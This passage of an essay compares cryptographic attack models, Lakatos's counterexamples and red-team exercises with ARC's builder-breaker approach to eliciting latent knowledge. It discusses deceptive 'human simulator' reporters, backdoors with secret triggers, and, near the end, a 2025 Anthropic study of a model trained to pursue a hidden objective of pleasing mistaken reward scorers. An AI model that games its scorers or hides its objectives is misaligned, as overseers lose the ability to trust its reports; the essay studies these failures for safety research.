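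The episode complicates ARC's hope of relying on a strategy after some years of failed attacks, since SIDH lasted eleven years and Rainbow seventeen. But Beullens's history of Rainbow suggests that years are a poor measure of scrutiny. Attempts to break Rainbow mostly died down after 2008 and picked up again when NIST's contest made it important. Researchers improved two older attacks in the second round, and in the third Beullens reduced the computation needed to break the smallest version by a factor of 2²⁰. The designers replied that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements. For much of those seventeen years, Rainbow remained unbroken partly because few people were trying hard to break it. NIST's process removed both schemes before they became standards, which is a good argument for paying people to attack a proposal while it can still be withdrawn.

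### How big a machine?

Since the attack's operations are known, engineers can estimate the hardware it needs. Qubits are error-prone, so a design must use many physical qubits to build each reliable one. Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design would factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours with 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the number of qubits to less than a million, with a running time of less than a week instead of eight hours. Both estimates assume the same hardware: a square grid in which each qubit interacts with its neighbours, an error rate of one in 1,000 operations, and a cycle of error correction every microsecond. Most of the reduction in qubits comes from better arithmetic and denser storage of idle qubits.

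Estimates from 2026 are lower still, but they assume different hardware. The Pinnacle design would use fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits and run for nearly a month. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that each of its qubits needs ten connections, some of which must cross, and that such a device may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 would require about 67,000 or 102,000 single-atom qubits, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel, and that the common 256-bit elliptic curves would require 19,000 to 26,000. The lowest of these figures for RSA-2048 comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026), which estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using a type of qubit designed to suppress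 one kind of error.

Cryptographers can have a good model of a quantum computer without knowing its best algorithms. The quantum attack in Anthropic's November 2026 papers applies to module lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If the lattice is built from a fixed number of components, the running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component, which is far slower than cryptographers had expected. CIRG found no danger to the present standards, which keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. But the panel expects the attack to improve, and it recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

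### Migration in 2026

Replacing keys is more urgent than replacing signatures, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists, but can't forge signatures until then. Deployment reflects this. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH, while the new signatures are still much rarer. The research organisation MITRE also found signatures lagging, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026).

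Governments and companies have set dates for the rest. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to change their key exchange by 2030 and their signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Google moved its target forward to 2029, according to *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The NSA's December 2 advisory told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the unpublished AI discovery behind the advisory new and valid. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

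Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Thirty years of preparing for a hypothetical quantum attacker have therefore produced a replacement that is ready now that AI has found weaknesses in the old mathematics. This was partly luck, since AI might have found its first serious weakness in the new mathematics instead.

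### A counterpart for AI

The training rule is the nearest equivalent, for a future AI, to the laws of quantum mechanics. Gradient descent is exact, and a network a thousand times larger would still follow it. But while Shor could derive his machine's output from its rules, nobody can derive from the training rule whether a network will contain a direct translator or a human simulator. Researchers can forecast roughly how far a larger model's loss will fall, but they can't tell from this which reporter it will contain, because both can have the same loss.

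ARC's theorem about backdoors suggests that alignment researchers would be asking too much if they copied the cryptographers more directly and demanded protection against every program that runs in a reasonable time. Under standard assumptions, no efficient defender can handle all reasonably small circuits. A useful model would have to describe a narrower class that includes every network training might produce and excludes most others. Cryptographers could use physics to write down a class of possible attackers, but ARC has only the word "plausible", so its players have to argue about each case.

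Cryptographers can also defend against a quantum computer without changing it, by replacing the encryption it could break, whereas alignment researchers have to make the dangerous machine itself trustworthy. Gidney's qubit estimate lets a government judge how close the threat is by comparing existing hardware with the hardware an attack requires, even if that requirement keeps falling. Alignment researchers have no similar calculation for the size of network, or the amount of training, at which an honest reporter would turn into a human simulator.

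## How counterexamples have reshaped theorems in mathematics

ARC's players argue using words such as "plausible" and "knows", which nobody has defined exactly. Mathematicians have also worked with inexactly defined terms, and some of their best definitions came out of disputes over counterexamples. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) retells one of these disputes as a classroom dialogue, with footnotes on the mathematicians whose opinions the pupils express.

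In 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2 for the prisms, pyramids and other solids he tried. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

### Cauchy's proof

In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof that treats the solid as a hollow surface made of thin rubber:

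1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes a face and leaves V and E alone, so if the formula is right, V − E + F is now 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex. The total again stays the same.

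The process ends with a single triangle, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Since steps 2 and 3 never changed the total, it must have been 1 after the cut and 2 before it. For a cube, the cut leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1, and adding five diagonals gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

Lakatos's pupils soon find a counterexample to step 3, though many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought the proof was conclusive. Removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's flattened network takes away a face but no edge or vertex, so the total drops to 0. The teacher admits that step 3 is false as stated and replaces it with a narrower claim about triangles on the boundary. A pupil then removes eight of the ten triangles in an order that splits the network in two, and the eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex. The teacher then claims only that some suitable order exists, without saying how to find it.

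Throughout this exchange, the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a step of the proof a local counterexample, and one that refutes the conclusion a global counterexample. The gap Shoup found in OAEP's security proof was local, since RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure for a different reason. Only global counterexamples count in ARC's game, so a breaker who refutes the builder's reasoning must still describe a bad reporter to win the round.

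### The shapes that broke the formula

The global counterexamples include the following shapes. The picture frame has four straight sides that meet at slanted joints, as most wooden frames do.

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | Step 1 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Step 1 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Step 2 |
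| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | An unstated assumption |

The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, so removing a face from one leaves the other closed and unable to lie flat. The frame has one surface, but the hole through it prevents flattening. The cube with a smaller cube on top does flatten, but the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube causes a problem, as Bloor (1978) explains in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*. A line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge cuts the ring open without dividing it in two, adding an edge but no face.

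The cylinder is a more awkward counterexample because it satisfies Step 2 vacuously. That step assumes that every diagonal divides a face, and a cylinder has no corners to draw diagonals between. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) describes the cylinder as refuting the theorem without refuting any of the stated steps. Cauchy had also assumed that drawing diagonals would eventually produce triangles, but nobody had written that assumption down.

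Another example is a picture frame whose front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. Steps 1 and 2 of Cauchy's proof both fail for this frame, but the two errors cancel, so vertices minus edges plus faces is still 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, as Euler's formula requires. Anyone who checked only the total would count the frame as support for Cauchy's reasoning, much as a trainer who checks only answers would count a human simulator's perfect training score as a sign of honesty.

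The idea for the hollow cube came from natural crystals, though some of these shapes look contrived. Simon Lhuilier, who described the cube in 1812–13, had seen crystals in a friend's collection that were transparent and had other crystals inside them.

### Three ways to respond

One response, which Lakatos calls monster-barring, is to deny that the counterexample is a polyhedron. Ernest de Jonquières argued in 1890 that the hollow cube was really two polyhedra. To exclude the picture frame, he required that every point in space lie on some plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. Lakatos suspected that de Jonquières had not noticed that this rule also excludes some ordinary dented solids. The extreme case is Richard Baltzer's 1860 proposal to reserve the word "polyhedron" for solids that satisfy V − E + F = 2, which makes the theorem true by definition and therefore worthless.

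In the alignment game, the builder can make a similar move by calling a failure story implausible. The objection can be fair, as when Christiano dropped his story about an AI that simulated every atom because the story contained a contradiction. It becomes monster-barring when the builder narrows the meaning of "plausible" after each defeat only because the last story succeeded. ARC partly guarded against this by saying in advance that only unambiguous failures count, so a builder can't invent that limit to escape a particular counterexample.

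A reply closely related to monster-barring keeps the shape but changes its description. Kepler's "urchin", a star-shaped solid, has 12 vertices, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, so V − E + F = −6. If each visible triangle counts as a face, the sum becomes 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. A builder could similarly say that the human simulator honestly answers a different question, namely whether the diamond would appear to be there, but the diamond's owner would still not know whether it is there.

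In exception-barring, mathematicians accept the counterexample and narrow the claim to exclude it. They could list exclusions, as in "all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or multiple structure", but the cylinder and the urchin meet these conditions and still violate the formula. Or they could restrict the claim to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is safe, but it leaves out countless shapes that obey the formula.

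When a mathematician limits a theorem to convex solids, the excluded solids pose no danger. An alignment researcher makes a similar restriction by advising people to build only AIs whose plans a person can follow. Christiano and colleagues considered this approach and were not satisfied, because if choosing plans by their predicted results turns out to be very effective, some developer will have a strong incentive to build such a system anyway.

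The response Lakatos prefers is lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step that the counterexample broke and making it a condition of the theorem. After this treatment, Euler's formula holds for every polyhedron that:

- can be stretched flat once it has lost a face;
- has no ring-shaped faces or others with holes in them;
- gives a triangulated network whose triangles someone can remove in an order that keeps the total fixed.

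These conditions explain why the hollow cube and the picture frame both fail, which a list of exclusions would not do. The prover-estimator debate theorem, which covers only stable arguments, came from a similar repair.

Lakatos recognised that such repairs have a drawback: "Proof-analysis, when increasing certainty, decreases content." The drawback is more serious in alignment, because the conditions added to a theorem can be harder to check. Anyone can see whether a solid has a tunnel, but a theorem about networks that contain a direct translator is of little use to a developer who can't tell whether a given network contains one. A builder therefore needs conditions that people can check or that training can enforce.

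It is also hard to know when the repair is complete. Bağçe and Başkent compare this to the problem of induction, since in practice people incorporate only the steps for which somebody has already found a counterexample. The cylinder broke an assumption that nobody had listed. ARC's builder, after answering every failure story so far, would likewise find it hard to know whether any remained.

The polyhedron dispute did end well. For a surface with g tunnels through it, and no ring-shaped faces, the general law is:

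V − E + F = 2 − 2g

The picture frame has g = 1, so its total of 0 follows from the law and is no longer an exception. Such work helped create topology, the study of properties that stretching doesn't change. ARC's counterexamples have started to produce concepts too. Its report introduced "ontology mismatch" to explain why one strategy failed, and the mismatch then became a research problem of its own.

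Bloor, a sociologist of science, drew a more radical conclusion from the same history. He held that being a counterexample is a status people give to an object. This fairly describes the argument about the word "polyhedron", but the hollow cube's total is 4 whatever people decide. ARC's stolen diamond example also mixes convention and fact, because people can disagree about what "knows" means, but the diamond is gone however they define the word.

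### One word in a proof about continuity

Lakatos's other main case also began with Cauchy, who claimed in 1821 that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a finite sum at every point, the sum is also continuous. A continuous function is, roughly, one whose graph has no jumps.

A simple modern counterexample is the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …, for x from 0 to 1. Its first n terms add up to xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks towards 0 when x is below 1 but stays at 1 when x is 1, so the infinite sum jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

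Cauchy compared the sum f at a point x with its value at a nearby point a. He replaced f at both points with the sum of its first n terms, fₙ, which is continuous. This works only if a single n makes the error small at a and at every nearby point. In the example, xⁿ falls below 0.01 only when n reaches 44 at x = 0.9, 459 at x = 0.99 and 4,603 at x = 0.999, and no single n is enough for every x below 1.

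In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception to the theorem and withdrew to power series, where he could prove continuity. Two decades later Philipp Seidel went back to the proof and found the hidden assumption. His repair requires what mathematicians now call uniform convergence, meaning that for every permitted error ε there is one N that works at every point. The proof then goes through, because for x close enough to a:

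|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − f_N(x)| + |f_N(x) − f_N(a)| + |f_N(a) − f(a)| < 3ε

The online discussion *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that Lakatos credited Seidel with discovering the method of proofs and refutations itself.

The mistake was to confuse "for every point there is an n" with "there is one n that works for every point". People can make the same mistake about alignment. Developers may find, for each new model, some amount of checking and retraining that makes it behave well. This does not give them what ARC's worst-case standard requires, a single strategy that works for every model.

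The logician Solomon Feferman objected in 1978 that Lakatos's pattern does not fit most mathematics. Lakatos had admitted only that real history might "deviate slightly" from it. Feferman's argument is stronger. In more than 350 years nobody found a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and its proof relied on a large body of theory about elliptic curves that mathematicians had built mostly for other reasons. Both of Lakatos's cases come from periods when mathematicians were still deciding what their basic terms meant. Alignment researchers are still deciding what theirs mean, so the pattern is relevant to their work. But if they only traded proposals and counterexamples, they would not develop anything like the theory used to prove Fermat's theorem.

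### Could ARC's arguments be made precise?

ARC defends its vague arguments by comparing them to informal proofs. Christiano and colleagues usually start from a rough idea that could lead to many training strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. The builder adds detail only when the breaker has difficulty doing this. Christiano and colleagues report that they very rarely need full precision to feel sure who will win.

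The term "informal proof" is used for two different things. When a mathematician today writes "by symmetry", trained readers can fill in the missing lines from shared definitions. Cauchy's readers had no shared definition of a polyhedron, and filling in his details took decades of argument about what he had meant. The teacher in the dialogue therefore uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a claim into smaller claims that people can each attack, and does not think that such a proof establishes the truth.

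The central idea of ARC's opening counterexample, an argument about hypothetical Bayes nets, held up when Friedl and his co-authors formalized it. ARC's side remark about human mistakes in the training data needed an extra condition, that the mistakes be learnable. Adding that condition is a small instance of lemma-incorporation. The formal version left out ontology mismatch, however, and ARC's arguments on that subject are still closer to Cauchy's proofs than to a modern proof with a few lines missing.

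Jaffe and Quinn argued in *Theoretical mathematics*, a much-debated 1993 article, that proof corrects speculation in mathematics as experiment does in science. ARC claims the same role for its game. Jaffe and Quinn's most serious example of a field working informally for too long is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. The school relied heavily on intuition and collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. In 1946 the subject was still so suspect that André Weil felt he had to defend his interest in it.

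Speculation can do harm even when it is right. Jaffe and Quinn blame the loose arguments in Henri Poincaré's founding paper on topology, published in 1895, for the 15 or 20 years that passed before the field really developed. Other researchers could not tell which parts to rely on, and they had little reason to repair the arguments because Poincaré already had the credit. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe and two colleagues had been working on. Two years later no proof had appeared, so the three resumed their work and found two proofs. The Russians eventually retracted their announcement.

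Jaffe and Quinn recommended that authors label speculation as speculation and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves it. ARC's report largely does this, since it presents its strategies alongside the counterexamples that defeat them. Their warning about speculative physics applies to the report more directly. Physicists whose theories made no testable predictions had no experiments to correct them, so they relied on mathematicians instead. Theorists who write about future AI systems can't experiment on those systems either, and they get proofs only where someone has supplied definitions. For their other claims, most of the correction comes from the breaker's counterexamples.

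Jaffe and Quinn had criticised William Thurston for never fully publishing the proof of a famous theorem about three-dimensional spaces. He replied a year later in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, objecting that they had reduced mathematics to a single scale from speculation to rigour. He thought its purpose was human understanding, and that its reliability came mostly from people thinking critically about ideas rather than from formal checking. Against their view, he also cited his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He had proved a series of results rigorously, but few people had learned to think the way he did, and other mathematicians left the field.

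Thurston explains well how mathematicians find theorems and pass them on. He is less convincing about how they avoid error, because the Italian geometers also had a rich shared understanding and it did not prevent their errors. ARC is trying to rule out rare failures, the kind that a group with a common intuition is most likely to miss.

Computer-checked proofs offer a different kind of assurance. In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture about polyhedra. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a certificate from Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. AI systems can now write long proofs in Lean, so ARC's critics can reasonably ask ARC to make an argument precise, which might have taken months of work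 in 2021.

Lean would have helped Cauchy's readers by requiring them to define "polyhedron" and "stretch flat" before it accepted a proof. It would not have checked whether those definitions were good. Under Baltzer's definition, for example, Euler's formula has a one-line proof that Lean would accept. A Lean proof that some training strategy produces an honest reporter would need the same scrutiny, and most of it should go to the definition of "honest".

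### Working on both sides

The computer scientist Nancy Lynch is known for proving that certain tasks are impossible for networks of computers. In 1985 she, Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure guarantees that the others will agree on a decision. She advises researchers to alternate between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none exists, switching when they get stuck. Someone who works only on the impossibility proof may be trying to rule out a task that is possible.

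ARC's game proceeds similarly, but its two sides are less evenly matched. Lynch's impossibility proofs cover every possible procedure, while ARC's breaker defeats one strategy, or one family of strategies, at a time. The closest Christiano and colleagues hoped to come to an impossibility proof was a test case that defeats every algorithm they could think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be solvable. If the breaker could no longer find a failure story, Christiano expected the players to start looking for a reason why none could exist.

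The conjecture in Huiberts's post shows how long such alternation can last. Linear programming looks for the best solution within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet with enough of each nutrient. Each limit is a flat side, or facet, of a polyhedron with one dimension for each quantity to be chosen. The simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, moves along the edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that in a polyhedron with d dimensions and n facets, a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners. A cube has d = 3 and n = 6, and its opposite corners are three edges apart.

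*Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?* (2012) credits Victor Klee and David Walkup with refuting the original statement in 1967. Their counterexample was an unbounded polyhedron, so mathematicians restricted the conjecture to bounded ones. That version stood until 10 May 2010, when Francisco Santos announced a 43-dimensional counterexample, according to his page *The Hirsch conjecture*. He and two colleagues soon found another with 20 dimensions and 40 facets, in which some corners are 21 edges apart, exceeding the conjecture's limit of 20. Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* gives 19 as the lowest dimension with a known counterexample and lists the four-dimensional case as unsolved.

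An excess of one edge in twenty hardly matters to users of the simplex method, so attention moved to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows longer paths as long as some fixed polynomial in n and d limits their length. Experts disagreed about whether it was true, and Huiberts recalls that most would not have bet either way. In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration that tried to settle the question but did not. *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent* (Black and Xue, July 2026) examined a version limited to "coherent" paths, a well-behaved type. Its title indicates that a proof of the conjecture would have had to do without such paths.

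Four months later, an AI disproved the conjecture. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes its counterexamples as polyhedra with d dimensions and 2d facets, the same ratio as a cube. The distance between their corners grows faster than any fixed power of d. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, a problem about patterns in families of sets that Kalai had posed to a later collaboration. Years of collective effort on Kalai's two problems had produced neither the counterexample nor the proof.

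A short counterexample can also go unnoticed for generations. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Fable 5, found a 216-character counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain polynomial maps are reversible. This is a reason for caution about trusting an alignment strategy because capable people have failed to break it.

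Huiberts says an AI told her that the smallest polyhedron in the Hirsch construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Simplex programs used in practice do not follow edges exactly. Many slightly alter the limits of the problem, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time. The counterexample therefore proves that this trick, which programmers were already using, makes a real difference.

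Industry relied on the simplex method for decades without a proof that it would always be fast. It would have failed ARC's worst-case standard, which is a fair argument against applying that standard everywhere. But the scheduling problems that airlines solve with the simplex method aren't designed to slow it down. The AI in the SmartVault, by contrast, searches for plans with convincing footage, so it may find the cases in which its reporter fails, even if they are rare.

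## What red-team exercises have shown and missed

A red team is a group assigned to attack a system or plan on its owner's behalf. Organisations that expect attackers to look for rare weaknesses often pay for one to look first. The attacker in a cryptographer's definition stands for every feasible program, but a red team is only a small sample of possible attackers, limited by a budget, a deadline and rules. A successful attack shows the owner that a flaw exists, just as a counterexample does for ARC's builder. If the team fails, there may be no flaw, or the team may have lacked the time, skill or permission to find one.

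### Penetrate and patch

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Sharing saved money but put secret and unclassified work in the same memory, with only the operating system to keep them apart. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) worried most about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data.

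On most machines of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own block of memory. The operating system needed to reach all of memory, so it usually ran without this restriction. A user could therefore request a routine service and supply a memory address that the user was not allowed to access. The service routine often could not identify its caller, so it could not check whether the request was allowed. An operating system had 100,000 or more instructions, nearly all of which ran with full privileges, and a mistake in any of them might let an attacker in.

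Experienced programmers had little difficulty breaking into such systems. Anderson argued that even a failed attack would not have justified certifying a system, because a large system could always contain a way in that nobody had found, and the supplier's next update might add another. Patches hid the known ways in but left the underlying weakness.

Karger and Schell, two Air Force officers, examined Multics between March 1972 and June 1973 and found serious vulnerabilities, which they reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they still considered Multics more secure than its 1970s rivals and the systems of 2002. They thought the individual flaws mattered much less than their demonstration that an attacker could plant malicious software inside the protection mechanism.

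Such software might include a trap door that opens when an accomplice types a particular string. If the string is eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tries a million at random has roughly one chance in 209,000 of finding it. ARC's backdoor game has a secret trigger of the same kind.

*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) calls the early approach "penetrate and patch" and says the work was endless in most cases. Anderson proposed instead to define "secure" formally and then send every request for data through a single mechanism, the reference monitor, which checks whether the user is entitled to the data. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to verify completely. Multics later moved some way in this direction when Honeywell, its manufacturer, built machines whose hardware automatically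 checked the addresses that users supplied, which dealt with a whole class of attacks at once.

Goldwasser and Micali followed this strategy for encryption a decade later, when they defined the goal and then proved that a scheme met it. ARC's builder would have trouble copying the second half of Anderson's plan, because nobody can yet identify a small part of a neural network and show that the honesty of the network's answers depends on that part alone.

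### Millennium Challenge 2002

Anderson was concerned with attacks that fail, but the US military's most disputed war game shows what can happen when the attack succeeds and the plan's owner controls the exercise.

U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination. The exercise cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations, with both live and simulated forces. The scenario was set in the Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, led the enemy force, called Red, against the American force, called Blue.

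Van Riper described the game from his side in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Blue moved its ships into the Gulf, rebuffed his offers to talk and issued an ultimatum that ran out on 27 July. He concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, by sea, by air and with missiles. He had expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to pilots with lights. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents, reports that the simulated Navy battle group was defeated in ten minutes and that some of the attacks came from commercial ships.

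The controllers ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship. A retired naval officer who reviewed the simulation's results thought the losses were much heavier and included major warships. It then emerged that a software fault had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When the officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off his list of losses. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

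Red had operated under restrictions from the start. It could not begin a major attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, and on 29 July the night rules were revised to let Blue, but not Red, start fights. The controllers refused Red's request to shoot down a transport aircraft because the computer processing Blue's deployment was too short of memory for them to change the run. Also on 29 July, the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and giving orders to Red's chief of staff. Live troops had to land on a fixed schedule and Red's simulated air defences were in the way, so the controllers prepared to switch the defences off. On 5 August they scripted the surrender of two islands that Blue lacked the strength to take. When Blue could not find Van Riper's character, they scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

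General Peter Pace defended the decision to revive the fleet, arguing that it gave 13 more days of experiment after the first, when Blue's forces would otherwise have sat idle. That justifies the revival, but it does not justify treating the rest of the exercise as a test against a free opponent, which was Van Riper's main complaint. He noted beside each intervention how badly it would distort the assessment, and he found it hard to see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess anything. He had lost command of his own side and was hardly neutral, but he quoted the controllers' messages with their dates and times.

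He also had reason to expect that the command would count scripted results as evidence. War on the Rocks recounts that in an exercise the year before, the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find the missiles. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas. Joint Forces Command could change the rules on its own authority, whereas Lakatos's monster-barrers had to defend their new definitions of "polyhedron" to other mathematicians. Van Riper's account did not become public until 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it.

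### Airport checkpoints

The best-known test of US airport security also became public against the wishes of the people in charge. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News story, reported that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover testers posed as passengers and carried mock explosives or banned weapons to checkpoints.

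Two years earlier, the TSA's head, John Pistole, had responded to a similar embarrassment by calling the testers "super terrorists". In remarks quoted by Digital Journal, he said they knew exactly what the equipment could detect and what procedures the screeners followed, and could hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. This objection would not have persuaded Shannon, who thought designers should assume that the enemy knows the system, but it is fair if the aim is to estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

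It does not seem to explain the 2015 results. Roth (2015), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, testified that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training. They had visited eight airports of different sizes and found the same failures of technology, procedure and human attention at each. Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, treats these as the tests that leaked, but ABC mentioned dozens of airports, so the two accounts may cover different rounds of testing.

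If the screeners had caught all 70 testers, that would have been much weaker evidence than this failure. If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, the chance of catching all 70 is (1 − p)⁷⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 1/24. A perfect score would therefore be hard to reconcile with a checkpoint that misses one weapon in 10, but not with one that misses one in 24. Even this limited conclusion would apply only to attempts like the auditors', and a terrorist could try something else.

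The finding also did not lead to a lasting repair. Screeners again performed poorly in covert tests in 2017. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the TSA had improved its own covert testing but still needed to deal with the weaknesses it found. A newer classified audit raised the question of whether passengers had been allowed to keep their shoes on before the scanners could detect threats hidden in them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* recounts how that audit stalled inside the department. Kristi Noem, then its secretary, told lawmakers that all the recommendations were already in force, but a memo from the inspector general undercut her testimony.

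### The design basis threat

Pistole and his critics were arguing about how strong an attacker a checkpoint should stop, which nobody had settled before the tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) settles this in advance for nuclear plants. Its written "design basis threat" describes the characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics of an attacking force that every plant must be able to defend itself against.

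The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how inspectors tested plant security in 2025. They walked round the site, learned where the guards would stand, and played out attacks on a tabletop model. Then, with help from serving special operations troops, they designed scenarios aimed at the weak points. In the second phase, a mock attack force tried to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The weapons and explosives were simulated, and a separate shift of guards kept protecting the plant during the exercise.

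The NRC completed 33 such exercises in 2025, up to two of them at a nuclear fuel facility, depending on the weather. It rated the defence effective in 30 and marginal in one, where the attackers "destroyed" part of a target set before the guards stopped them. It rated the other two ineffective, and there have been zero to two such ratings each year since 2018. The NRC can also rate an exercise indeterminate if an anomaly spoils it, but no exercise received that rating in 2025. A result may count as indeterminate instead of effective if the guards win by doing something their own strategy did not foresee.

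These results show how plants fare against the attacker described in the document, and that description can be wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, written by longstanding critics of the agency, reports that the NRC increased the assumed number of attackers after the September 11 attacks. A plant that was adequately defended under the old description might have failed under the new one with the same guards and fences. Officials choose the number of attackers rather than deriving it from a theorem, and they have to weigh the danger against what they can reasonably demand of a company's guards.

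Cryptographers also choose their threat models, and they can choose badly, as when SSH was modeled without its length field. But within the chosen model, a reduction covers every feasible attacker, whereas a mock assault tries only one or two of the plans that the design basis threat permits. The NRC now intends to give plants a larger part in planning the exercises and, after 2028, to watch a single exercise that each plant conducts itself. This will save effort, but it gives more say over the choice of attack to the people with the most to lose from a bad result.

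ARC has no document that settles which failure stories are plausible. A written list of what the breaker may assume would make rounds easier to judge and let outsiders object to omissions, but it would also tempt builders to design for the list.

### Red teams for AI models

AI companies and regulators have adopted the term "red-teaming" without agreeing on what it covers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors (2024) examined recent industry cases and surveyed the research literature. They found unresolved questions about what the practice is, what part it can play in regulation and how it relates to red-teaming in computer security. They thought it useful as a broad label, but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises. A company that reports only that it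 red-teamed a model has told the public little, because a weekend of hostile prompts and a month with full access to the model could both be called red-teaming.

Most red teams cannot measure what they miss, because nobody knows how many flaws there are. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a flaw. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please the automated scorers used in training even where the scorers were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that found it could study the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies.

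The fourth team's failure fits ARC's worry that behaviour alone may not reveal what a model is doing, but one team is too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The other teams' success also calls for caution, because the researchers planted the objective by putting documents about the scorers' mistakes into the training data, which left a trail for the teams to follow. An objective that arose by accident might leave none. The airport auditors had a milder version of this problem, since a mock bomb can be modelled on a real one, but nobody has a confirmed example of the kind of AI ARC fears to use as a model.

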